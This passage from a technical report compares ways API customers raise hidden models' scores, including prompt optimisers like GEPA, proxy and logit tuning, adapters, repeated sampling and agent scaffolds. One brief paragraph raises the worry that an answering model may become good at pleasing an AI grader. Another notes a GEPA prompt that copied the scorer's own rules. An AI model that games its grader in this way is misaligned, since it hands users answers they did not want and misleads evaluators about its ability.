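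The final validation score tends to be higher than the score on new tasks, because the search keeps whichever prompt did best on the validation examples, partly by chance. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), GEPA raised an agent's validation score by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874, but raised its score on 500 new tasks by 0.079. A better average can also hide new mistakes. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) ran a similar optimiser for GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, on 49 questions about hearsay in US law. With the new prompt, the model corrected seven of its answers but got six questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

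### GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini through its API on six tasks, using an average of 3,936 rollouts per task. They also took prompts found by searching on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Task | Starting prompts | GEPA | Prompts found on Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 38.00 | 69.00 | 65.67 |
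| IFBench (obeying precise instructions) | 47.79 | 52.72 | 49.83 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 46.33 | 51.67 | 54.67 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 78.57 | 94.47 | 90.05 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.33 | 59.33 | 52.67 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 58.20 | 64.13 | 59.31 |
| Average | 53.03 | 65.22 | 62.03 |

The average across the six tasks rose by 12.2 points. MIPROv2 reached 58.67 and TextGrad reached 59.14. HotpotQA gained 31 points, and the other five tasks gained 8.4 on average.

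HotpotQA also shows what GEPA adds to a prompt. The HotpotQA system searches for documents, summarises them, and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for that last step was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It didn't mention that a search had already taken place. An engineer who understood the system could have written GEPA's version, which explains that the new query should look for whatever the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

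The prompts found on Qwen3 8B kept about three-quarters of the average gain. An outsider could therefore do much of the search on a free model and pay for the hidden one only at the end. But on the two mathematics tasks, these prompts gained only 3.3 and 1.1 points. Lesort and colleagues also found less reliable transfer in their chess experiments. When they tried prompts on models other than the ones the prompts had been optimized for, average accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings and fell in 16.

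Much of GEPA's gain may not depend on its more elaborate parts. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) reran the six tasks and added a method close to APE. This method repeatedly shows a model a few random training examples and asks for a prompt, scores each prompt on 15 to 50 validation examples, and keeps the best. On GPT-4.1 Mini, both methods raised the average from 50.20 to 61.14, and the simple one used 55% fewer rollouts. GEPA was six points ahead on HotpotQA and almost five on LiveBench-Math, while the simple method did better on IFBench, HoVer and PUPA. These were single runs, so the exact tie means little, but they suggest that a tester could get a large part of the available gain by having a model write a few dozen prompts, testing them all and keeping the best.

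### Where the gains shrink

Zhou and colleagues tried three prompt optimisers on DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The optimisers were EvoPrompt; ProTeGi, which rewrites prompts using written criticism; and BPO, which uses a small model trained on human preferences. The four tasks were rating the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news stories by topic, summarising chats and simplifying sentences.

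The average relative gain on each task was between about 1% and 3%, so the changes in percentage points were smaller. On film reviews, EvoPrompt raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 56.0% to 56.6%, or three more correct answers out of 500. EvoPrompt's relative gain on that task was 12% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and 5.9% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

The new prompts for the large models mostly swapped synonyms or added a phrase such as "news article". Zhou and colleagues suggest that small models benefit from such hints and large ones don't need them. That seems plausible for these tasks, since one line is enough to explain them to a large model. It applies less to a task like HotpotQA, where the starting prompt left out how the system worked.

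Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, compared four families of prompt optimiser on models that reason before they answer, mainly Alibaba's qwen3.8-flash. The four were GEPA, two that change a prompt one component at a time, and ESPO, which diagnoses errors and chooses among several rewrites. On financial analysis, where the starting prompt scored about 0.67 out of 1, GEPA gained 0.002, well below the 0.007 difference between repeated runs on the same day. None of the optimisers produced a statistically significant gain on this model.

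Most of the tests were small, with 20 held-out examples and a search budget that Yang and Li give as eight rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues had used thousands. A larger test used 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. Five methods scored between 85.3% and 86.8% on it, and GEPA tried 28 rewrites without accepting any.

GEPA did find a better prompt for OpenAI's gpt-6 on the financial task, raising its score from 0.704 to 0.844. Yang and Li traced part of the gain to a section of the prompt that reproduced the scorer's own rules, which GEPA had inferred from feedback. Removing that section lowered the score by 0.035, and they attribute the other 0.105 of the gain to better instructions on matters such as the order of calculations and the meaning of accounting terms. A strong reasoning model could therefore still gain from a better prompt on this task. The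 flat result on qwen3.8-flash might mean that no such prompt exists for that model, or that a short search missed it.

Lesort and colleagues tested more models on 1,118 chess puzzles from the website Lichess, using half for the search and half for testing. Every model started with the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move", along with the position and a list of legal moves. Six optimisers then searched for prompts for each of eight models, with three runs per combination.

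| Model | Starting accuracy (%) | Best average after optimization (%) | Significant gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | 5.90 | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | 9.30 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | 10.44 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | 12.28 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | 16.28 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | 33.87 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | 31.72 (unchanged prompt) | No |
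| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90 | 32.74 | No |

Fourteen of the 47 combinations of model and optimiser passed the significance test. About two would pass by chance alone, so most of these gains are probably real. But only one of the six optimisers helped DeepSeek V4 Pro significantly, so its result is less certain.

GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark, which didn't benefit, wrote about 1,500 and 8,200 tokens per move, while Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite wrote 14. Models that already reason at length may gain less from advice on how to approach a puzzle. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote only about 12 tokens per move and didn't improve significantly either.

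A method that only adds worked examples to the prompt raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's score by 6.1 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's by 8.5. Yang and Li also suspect that examples interfere with gpt-6's reasoning, though they base this on a single small comparison in mathematics.

### Weak starting prompts

An optimiser can gain a lot by repairing a bad prompt. Han and Kim (2026) ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* Their starting prompt for HotpotQA told the model to reply with only a structured data object, which left it no room to reason. The model answered 19.3% of the questions correctly with this prompt and 53.6% with GEPA's prompts.

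The new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before answering, even though they still contained the instruction not to. Many answers then hit the 200-token limit before giving a result. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, GEPA's prompts reached 62.2% and MIPROv2's 63.9%, while the starting prompt stayed at 19.3%. They didn't test the effect of reasoning separately, but it probably accounts for much of the gain. A model that always reasons before answering would gain less from such prompts. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the starting prompt already scored 90.8%, and none of the three optimisers made a real difference.

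Some of the improvement doesn't require examples. Melcer and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to improve a one-line prompt without showing it any questions, and accuracy rose significantly on two of their three tests. When an optimiser starts from a bare prompt, its measured gain therefore includes improvements that a careful person would have made at the outset.

Strong models can also do very badly with a poor prompt. When Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find additions to the prompt that hurt performance, the method inserted irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the format instructions instead of a number, even though it could still do the mathematics.

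### Missing task rules

Some prompts lack a rule that the model could easily follow if told. The rule may concern the task, like the second search in HotpotQA, or only how the test marks answers. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorted a model's errors and found that most came from wordy answers. Telling the model to give the minimum phrase brought accuracy to 66.0%. On PUPA, Chen's simple method gained 13.3 points with a short prompt built around one rule for removing private details.

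For the firm with the complaints, these are real gains, since its rules are what the model lacks.

Tasks differ in how much a general rule can help. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, had Qwen3-4B write 16 prompts and sampled 128 responses for each prompt and question. If prompt n succeeds with probability pₙ and the tester takes M responses to a question, the expected variation in the measured scores of N prompts is

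(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average success rate. The first term comes from luck in sampling the responses and shrinks as M grows. The second comes from real differences between the prompts, which are what an optimiser needs to find.

The real differences between prompts were larger than the sampling noise on IFBench but smaller on AIME, and GEPA improved results on IFBench but not on AIME. Detecting a small difference can take many attempts. If one prompt succeeds 50% of the time and another 52%, a tester needs about 5,000 attempts with each before the difference is twice its standard error.

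Using more questions did not solve the problem on AIME, because a prompt that helped with one question often hurt on another, and the effects cancelled out. The agent in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* similarly found that adding mathematical advice to its AIME prompt helped on training questions but not on new ones, so it began removing that advice.

Other AIME results conflict. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 10 points, and Chen found a gain of eight, but the optimiser built by Mitra and Mahmud lowered the same model's score by three. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so each is worth about three points.

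### Missing knowledge

Rewording a question can't supply a fact the model lacks, which is how Yang and Li explain the GPQA-Diamond result. They saw the same pattern on a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. GEPA derived rules about chemical notation and physics from its failures, but these did not help with new questions. But every method got only two or three of 30 test questions right, so a modest improvement would have been hard to see.

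A prompt can include facts if someone supplies them. For example, a firm can paste its refund policy into every request. Prompt search has trouble when each question needs a different fact that neither the examples nor the prompt-writing model contains, and fine-tuning on the same small set of examples would probably have trouble too. If prompt search doesn't improve performance on such questions, that doesn't show that API users are losing anything, unless people with access to the weights also have data that would teach the missing knowledge.

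### Feedback that does not act like a gradient

Melcer and colleagues tested whether TextGrad-style methods work because they act like gradients, as the name suggests. A real gradient computed from wrong answers would push a model towards wrong answers, so they gave the optimiser false answers to its training questions. They then measured the resulting prompts on GPQA-Diamond, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operations. Accuracy was not significantly lower than with true answers. They ran 30 trials of the main versions, which would usually detect a large drop in accuracy but not a small one.

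When training ran for 100 steps on 30 questions, accuracy on those questions stayed about where it had been after the first ten steps, whereas a gradient method would normally have started to memorise them. Melcer and colleagues think the feedback mostly produces general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping within the length limit, and rarely anything specific to a question.

One of the best prompts found for the liar puzzles included the false claim that every puzzle has a definite answer. The claim came from a mistake by the model giving feedback, but it raised accuracy because Claude answered "unknown" too often and "unknown" was rarely correct.

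If optimisers mainly generate plausible advice and keep what scores well, they can find only prompts that the model behind them would write. Gong and Wen analysed thousands of successive prompts from three optimisers to look for kinds of edit that reliably help. In their main analysis, only two of 60 links between a type of edit and a type of task remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On tasks with a sequence of steps, edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with better results, and edits that added redundant information with worse ones.

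Standard prompt optimisers can miss better prompts. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that it treated as a black box. The trained model received ten of gpt-oss-20b's attempts, wrote a prompt, and was rewarded based on how well gpt-oss-20b then did. On Enigmata, a set of puzzles, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose from about 35% to 52%. The trained model's prompts beat those from the optimisers GEPA and TextGrad on Enigmata and on a set of hard reasoning problems, even though both optimisers used the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol to write their prompts. GEPA and TextGrad did better on a planning test.

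Training the prompt writer took 12,800 prompts, each tested on ten questions. That is about 128,000 calls to gpt-oss-20b if each prompt was tried once per question. Few API customers would pay for that many calls to a frontier model, although the trained prompt writer also improved other models without further training. A researcher who runs GEPA, finds no gain and treats the result as the best black-box score may therefore be underestimating what text prompts can do and overstating the access gap.

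## Training a small open model to correct the hidden one

A prompt optimiser can influence a hidden model only by changing its prompt. If the API also returns log-probabilities, a customer can correct the model's output numerically. The customer trains a small open model, called a proxy model, on the task and adds what it learned to the hidden model's logits, leaving the hidden model's weights unchanged.

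### One prediction with proxy tuning

Proxy tuning, which Liu, Han and colleagues introduced in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), uses two copies of the small model. One has had fine-tuning on the task and the other has not. For each new token, the method computes

combined = hidden + (tuned small − untuned small)

where each term is a list of logits, and softmax turns the result into probabilities.

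Suppose a customer complains about being charged twice for a late parcel, which the firm's rules count as billing. With invented logits, the sum might look like this:

| Category | Hidden | Untuned small | Tuned small | Tuned − untuned | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Billing | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 | 4.0 |
| Returns | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

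On its own, the hidden model assigns a probability of 69% to delivery and 25% to billing. Training raised the small model's logit for billing by 2 and lowered the other two by 0.5. Proxy tuning applies the same changes to the hidden model's logits, assuming that training would have moved them in much the same direction. This raises the probability of billing to 81% and lowers that of delivery to 18%.

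The tuned small model alone would have chosen billing, at 77%. The sum also equals tuned small + (hidden − untuned small), which describes a small model corrected by a large one. The combined system's score therefore doesn't show which model was responsible for it.

### What a larger model adds

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, Meta's open model family from 2023. They used the 7-billion-parameter chat model and its untuned base version to steer the 70-billion-parameter base model. This closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and Meta's chat version of it, averaged over five measures.

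Most of that gap is easy to close because base models often fail to answer the question at all. The small chat model alone closes about 76% of it by the same measure. The combination's results also vary widely around the average. On one truthfulness test, it beat the large chat model, so it closed more than 100% of the gap. On grade-school arithmetic, it scored 32.0%, compared with 23.0% for the small chat model and 51.8% for the large one.

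The large model helped most when it had more relevant knowledge than the small one. The small model scored 55.8% after fine-tuning on trivia questions. Combining it with the 70-billion-parameter base model raised this to 62.7%, close to the 63.1% from fine-tuning the large model directly. The large model helped least with programming, where a small model already specialised in code did better alone than in combination in three of four comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general training adds little once a model has been tuned for a particular field.

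### Consistent Proxy Tuning

Plain proxy tuning trains the small model to be right on its own, then uses it as one term in a sum. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CPT*, proposed training it to make the sum right. Their method, Consistent Proxy Tuning, minimises

L( tuned small + α × (hidden − untuned small), correct answer )

where L is the usual error and α sets how much the hidden model counts. Only the tuned small model changes during training. The hidden model's logits enter as fixed numbers, so the method needs no gradients from it.

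If the hidden model already gives the right answer a high probability, the error is small and training changes the small model little. In the complaint example, the hidden model and the untuned small model both score delivery one logit above billing. These differences cancel, so the small model has to learn the billing rule by itself.

With Llama 2 and six datasets, He and colleagues measured these average accuracies:

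- 54.89% for the untuned 13-billion-parameter model, which played the hidden one
- 70.62% for the 7-billion-parameter model alone, after LoRA training
- 70.58% for plain proxy tuning
- 72.99% for Consistent Proxy Tuning
- 76.49% for LoRA training of the 13-billion-parameter model itself

On average, plain proxy tuning did not improve on the small model. Consistent Proxy Tuning improved on it by 2.4 points but remained 3.5 points below direct training. It also needs the hidden model's logits for every training example, which means nearly 400,000 queries for some common datasets.

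### Replacing most queries with estimates

In *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, Xie, Wan and colleagues query the hidden model on about 1% of the examples and estimate its logits for nearly all the rest. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the untuned small model on the whole training set. For each example, record an embedding of the input and the small model's logits.
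2. Go through the examples and keep one only if it differs enough, on both measures, from every example kept so far.
3. Query the hidden model on the kept examples.
4. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts values at new points from their similarity to known points and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
5. Train the small model as in Consistent Proxy Tuning, using the estimates. Where the uncertainty is above a threshold, query the hidden model instead.

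For a new input x, the estimate of each logit is

ŝ(x) = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ s

Here, s holds the logits from step 3, k the similarities between x and the kept examples, and K the similarities among the kept examples. I is the identity matrix and σ² allows for noise.

On the Llama 2 pair, steps 3 and 5 together used 1.38% of the queries that Consistent Proxy Tuning would have needed. This reduction applies only to training, and the finished system still queries the hidden model for every question it answers.

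In one test on judging grammar, Xie and colleagues used only two queries for 8,551 training sentences. The estimated logits were then very different from the real ones, yet accuracy held up. They suggest that the estimates still captured the broad pattern of the hidden model's answers, and that the noise may even have helped. A simpler explanation is that the small model learned the task from the training answers and needed almost nothing from the hidden model.

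### The small model on its own

Xie and colleagues tested their method on eleven datasets covering text classification, question answering and logical inference between sentences. They used four pairs of open models and treated the second model in each pair as closed. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

| | Llama 2 (7B, 13B) | Mistral 7B (v0.1, v0.2) | Qwen3 (8B, 14B) | DeepSeek-R1 distilled (14B, 32B) |
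| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Hidden" model, untuned | 55.92 | 77.22 | 84.86 | 79.26 |
| Proxy alone, full fine-tuning | 85.33 | 87.53 | 90.81 | 90.81 |
| Plain proxy tuning | 84.92 | 81.85 | 84.03 | 87.46 |
| Consistent Proxy Tuning | 86.41 | 86.75 | 91.76 | 92.75 |
| Gaussian-process method | 86.85 | 87.16 | 92.10 | 92.53 |
| "Hidden" model, LoRA | 85.79 | 88.02 | 89.65 | 88.32 |
| "Hidden" model, full fine-tuning | 88.58 | 90.38 | 92.56 | 94.08 |

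In the headline result, combining the two models raises the Llama 2 score from 55.92 to 86.85, a gain of 30.9 points. The proxy, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, scores 85.33 alone, which accounts for 29.4 of those points, so combining it with the 13-billion-parameter model adds 1.5. On the Mistral pair, the combination scores 0.4 points below the proxy alone, and on the other two pairs it scores 1.3 and 1.7 points above. Plain proxy tuning scores below the proxy alone on all four pairs. The table gives no margins of error, so the small differences between the combination and the proxy may partly reflect luck.

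The low starting point also inflates the gain. The untuned Llama model scored 51% and 48% on two yes-or-no tests, about the same as random guessing. It answered without worked examples, and adding them might have raised its scores considerably.

The combination's one-point lead over LoRA on Llama 2 reflects a weak LoRA run, since full fine-tuning of the same model reached 88.58. On one dataset, LoRA lowered the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy from 93.6% to 89.4%. The combination trails the best white-box result by 1.7 points on Llama 2 and by 0.5 to 3.2 points on the other pairs.

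These averages include many tasks that a small model can learn almost completely. But in the Llama results for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the proxy alone scored 53.85%, the untuned larger model 57.19%, the combination 61.20% and the fully fine-tuned larger model 74.92%. The access gap was therefore nearly 14 points. He et al. found a gap of about 10 points on the same dataset, with LoRA as the white-box method. ARC-Challenge also accounts for 44% of the combination's average lead over the proxy, although it has only 299 test questions.

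The hidden model matters more when training data are scarce. With 100 to 12,000 training examples per dataset, the Llama proxy alone averaged 66.60% and the combination averaged 72.91%. Plain proxy tuning reached 72.54%, so nearly all of the improvement came from adding the larger model's logits at the end. With 100 examples for ARC-Challenge, the combination scored 56.52%, slightly less than the larger model scored without training.

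The combined score is useful to a business, which can deploy the whole system, but a tester who wants to know what the hidden model can do learns much less from it. If the hidden model were an exact copy of the untuned proxy, the two would cancel in the formula, leaving only the tuned proxy's logits. On the Llama tasks, this system would score 85.33%, an apparent 39-point improvement in the hidden model, even though the hidden model had contributed nothing. A high combined score therefore doesn't show that the hidden model had the skill, or how much fine-tuning would improve it. The tester needs at least the tuned proxy's own score for comparison.

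### Meeting the requirements on a commercial API

Logit methods need the hidden model's log-probability for every token that could be the answer. Log-probabilities work as well as logits because the two differ by the same constant for every token, which doesn't change the softmax output. The proxy must also use the same vocabulary as the hidden model, or the customer has to match tokens between the two vocabularies. For answers longer than one token, the API must let the customer continue a partial response, since the combined system chooses one token at a time.

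Liu and colleagues tried proxy tuning on GPT-3.5, whose API returned only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partial answer. They therefore used multiple-choice questions about recent news, which can be answered with one letter. They trained the proxy on news articles retrieved for the same questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The tuned proxy alone scored 37.2%, so the gain here came from combining the two models.

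Xie and colleagues faced the same five-token limit with Qwen-Plus, a commercial model from Alibaba. They asked the model whether one sentence follows from another and worded the prompt so that "yes" and "no" would almost always be among the five tokens. They used open Qwen3 models as proxies and matched the returned tokens to the proxies' vocabulary. Training took 31 queries for 2,490 examples.

Qwen-Plus alone answered 250 of 275 test questions correctly (90.9%). Adding the largest proxy, a 14-billion-parameter model, raised the total to 257, but that proxy answered 254 correctly by itself. The smallest proxy, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 80.7% alone, and adding it to Qwen-Plus raised the total to 251. The test can't show how much performance is lost through API-only access, because there is no white-box score for Qwen-Plus to compare against.

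The requirement that the models share a vocabulary is the easier one to relax. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) combines models' predictions over bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. With this method, two 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steered Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different vocabulary, and the combination consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned model. But the method still requires the larger model's predicted probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra's API does not return.

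An even simpler correction uses no proxy model. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) learns one fixed number for each token in the vocabulary and adds it to that token's logit at every step. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on competition mathematics from 30.3% to 33.1%. Because the numbers are the same for every question, they can make the model more likely to finish cleanly or use the right format, but they can't indicate which calculation to do. When the goal was shorter answers, the method cut the average length from 941 tokens to 864, while GRPO training with LoRA cut it to 466. The API must return token probabilities during learning and let customers adjust logits afterwards.

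### Adapters that need only text

Two other designs work with black-box access. *BBox-Adapter* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model of 0.1 to 0.3 billion parameters to score text. The hidden model generates several versions of the next sentence, the scorer keeps the best few, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

On four question-answering datasets, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores by an average of 6.4 points. Fine-tuning the same model through Microsoft's hosted service raised them by 9.2. The adapter did better on arithmetic (74.3% against 69.9%) but much worse on truthfulness (83.6% against 95.0%). The service offered few training settings, so fine-tuning may be able to do better than these results. On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the adapter raised the open model Mixtral's accuracy from 59.9% to 66.1%, while LoRA raised it to 76.0%.

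A correct answer from BBox-Adapter is better evidence of the hidden model's ability than one from proxy tuning, because in BBox-Adapter the hidden model writes every sentence. The evidence is weaker on yes-or-no questions, where the hidden model may guess both answers and the scorer can then pick the right one.

The second design, from *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), trains a small model with GRPO, as Singhal and colleagues did, but this model writes separate advice for each question, which is added to the hidden model's prompt. Training directly against a frontier model could take 32,000 calls, so the researchers trained advisors with cheaper models and then used them with stronger ones. An advisor trained with GPT-4.1 Mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax calculations from 67.2% to 85.6%, though the test had only 25 cases. On MATH-500, a set of competition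 problems, an advisor gave GPT-4o Mini no significant gain.

Asawa and colleagues also compared the method with reinforcement learning on the answering model's own weights. The task was translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, and the answering model was the open Qwen2.5 7B. Its score on a 100-point measure of similarity to reference translations was 31.2 at the start, 39.0 with a trained 3-billion-parameter advisor, and 42.4 after direct training. The advisor recovered about 70% of the gain from direct training. Both scores were still rising when training stopped, so more training might have narrowed or widened the 3.4-point gap. The comparison also doesn't separate the 7-billion-parameter model's own work from any translation the advisor included in its advice.

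## Gains from repeated sampling, tools and agent software

An API customer with only black-box access can also get better results without training anything. The customer can pay for longer reasoning, ask the same question many times, or run the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and lets it keep working. Researchers call the computing used by these methods test-time compute because it happens when the model answers.

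### Many attempts at one question

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them fail. A model that succeeds one time in ten fails ten times in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. Its pass@10 is therefore about 65%.

The benefit is usually smaller in practice because attempts share the same weights and prompt, so a misunderstanding that ruins one attempt tends to ruin the next. Suppose a model's success rate averages 10% over a set of questions. If it has a 10% chance on every question, ten attempts at each will solve 65% of them. If it has a 20% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest, ten attempts will solve 45%. If it always solves one question in ten and never solves the others, ten attempts will solve 10%, the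 same as one attempt. GPT-6 Astra's users can't raise the temperature to make attempts less alike, so they have to vary the prompt instead.

Published scores sometimes count several attempts. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what compiled software does. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a 70% success rate per attempt would produce that score. If some tasks were harder than others, the success rate for a single attempt must have been above 70% and could have been as high as 99.2%.

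### Choosing among the answers

pass@k counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, but a user still has to find the right one. Picking one of the ten answers at random leaves the success rate at 10%.

Some tasks have a built-in check for success, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether an attempt to break into a computer works. Pass@k is then a sensible measure when testing for dangerous abilities, provided an attacker could also keep trying after a failure. It is less relevant if the first failed attempt would set off an alarm.

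Most checkers make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds one time in ten, the checker accepts 100 correct answers and 45 wrong ones out of 1,000 attempts, so an accepted answer is right 69% of the time, however many attempts the user makes. If the model succeeds only one time in 100, the figure drops to 17%, so the checker must be very accurate when successes are rare. When the checker is another language model, the answering model may also be good at pleasing it. Mowshowitz (2026) raises this concern about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and warns that an answer an AI grader rates highly may not be what the user wanted.

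A majority vote needs no checker, but it helps only when the right answer is also the most common one. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 60% of the time, a vote among 11 independent attempts is right 75% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the vote lowers this to 25%. The firm that sorts complaints has no checker for a new complaint, and if the model usually misfiles double charges for late parcels under "delivery", voting makes that mistake more consistent.

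Attempts can also build on one another. A user can send the model the compiler's error message or the program's measured speed and ask for a better version. Agrawal and colleagues used their prompt optimiser GEPA in this way on NPUEval, a set of tasks that involve writing code for a type of AI chip. The average score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 4.25% to 30.52%. GEPA searched for good answers to these specific tasks, so the result doesn't show that one better prompt would help as much on new tasks. The gain also depends on accurate feedback from a compiler and a chip.

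### Tools and scaffolds

A scaffold sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model outputs a tool call, such as a search or a piece of code to run. The scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the budget runs out.

Tools can give a model information that training can't. For example, the complaints firm could let the model look up a customer's payment record to check whether they were charged twice yesterday, which it couldn't learn from fine-tuning on old complaints. The model can also write code to do long calculations, and the results will be exact if the code is correct.

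Adding guidance to the scaffold doesn't always improve an agent's results. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 107 planning problems like those in freight and staffing. To pass, a plan had to obey every hard constraint and come close enough in quality to a reference solution. The best agent passed 35.5% of all tasks and 20.6% of the hard ones. When the researchers added written procedures for this kind of work, agents produced valid plans for hard tasks more often, but their pass rate did not reliably improve. The researchers ran OpenAI's models in the Codex scaffold and all the others in Claude Code, so their ranking compares pairs of model and scaffold.

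### One model, several scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

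In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on those games with the standard scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to memory. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised a long history (compaction). The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

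An outside team scored much higher with the same model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a scaffold called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema. Part of this score came from repeated attempts, because the team reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result. They used the test's own score to decide which games to rerun and which results to keep, and a user facing a new problem wouldn't have that score.

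ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, now reports results for two set-ups. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the provider adapter, uses the developer's own features for keeping hidden reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's best scores as 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the provider adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

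| Model | Standard set-up (%) | Other set-up (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3 | 38.3 (reasoning kept, compaction) | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3 | 95.35 (Schema) | 82.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 (provider adapter) | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 (provider adapter) | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 (provider adapter) | 47.7 |

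The weights are the same within each row. Across the games that GPT-6 Astra solved in both set-ups, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, so the better set-up's gains did not come simply from using more computation.

Reasoning effort strongly affected GPT-6 Astra's score with the standard scaffold but barely affected it with the adapter. With the standard scaffold, the model scored 17.5% at the low setting, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high, 59.3% at extra high and 62.7% at the maximum. The gains shrink towards the top, a pattern that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes as typical when reasoning time increases. With the adapter, all five settings scored between 98.0% and 99.9%. To play these games, the model mostly needed to retain what it had already worked out, but a tester who tried only the standard scaffold might have concluded that it needed heavy reasoning.

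Comparisons between models are misleading when the set-ups differ. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in a single ARC-AGI-3 column, but the first score comes from the standard set-up and the second from the adapter. On the standard set-up alone, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between the two models, so about 55 of the 92 points came with the new model and 37 with the new set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore only partly right to attribute the high score to the software.

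### How these spreads compare with access gaps

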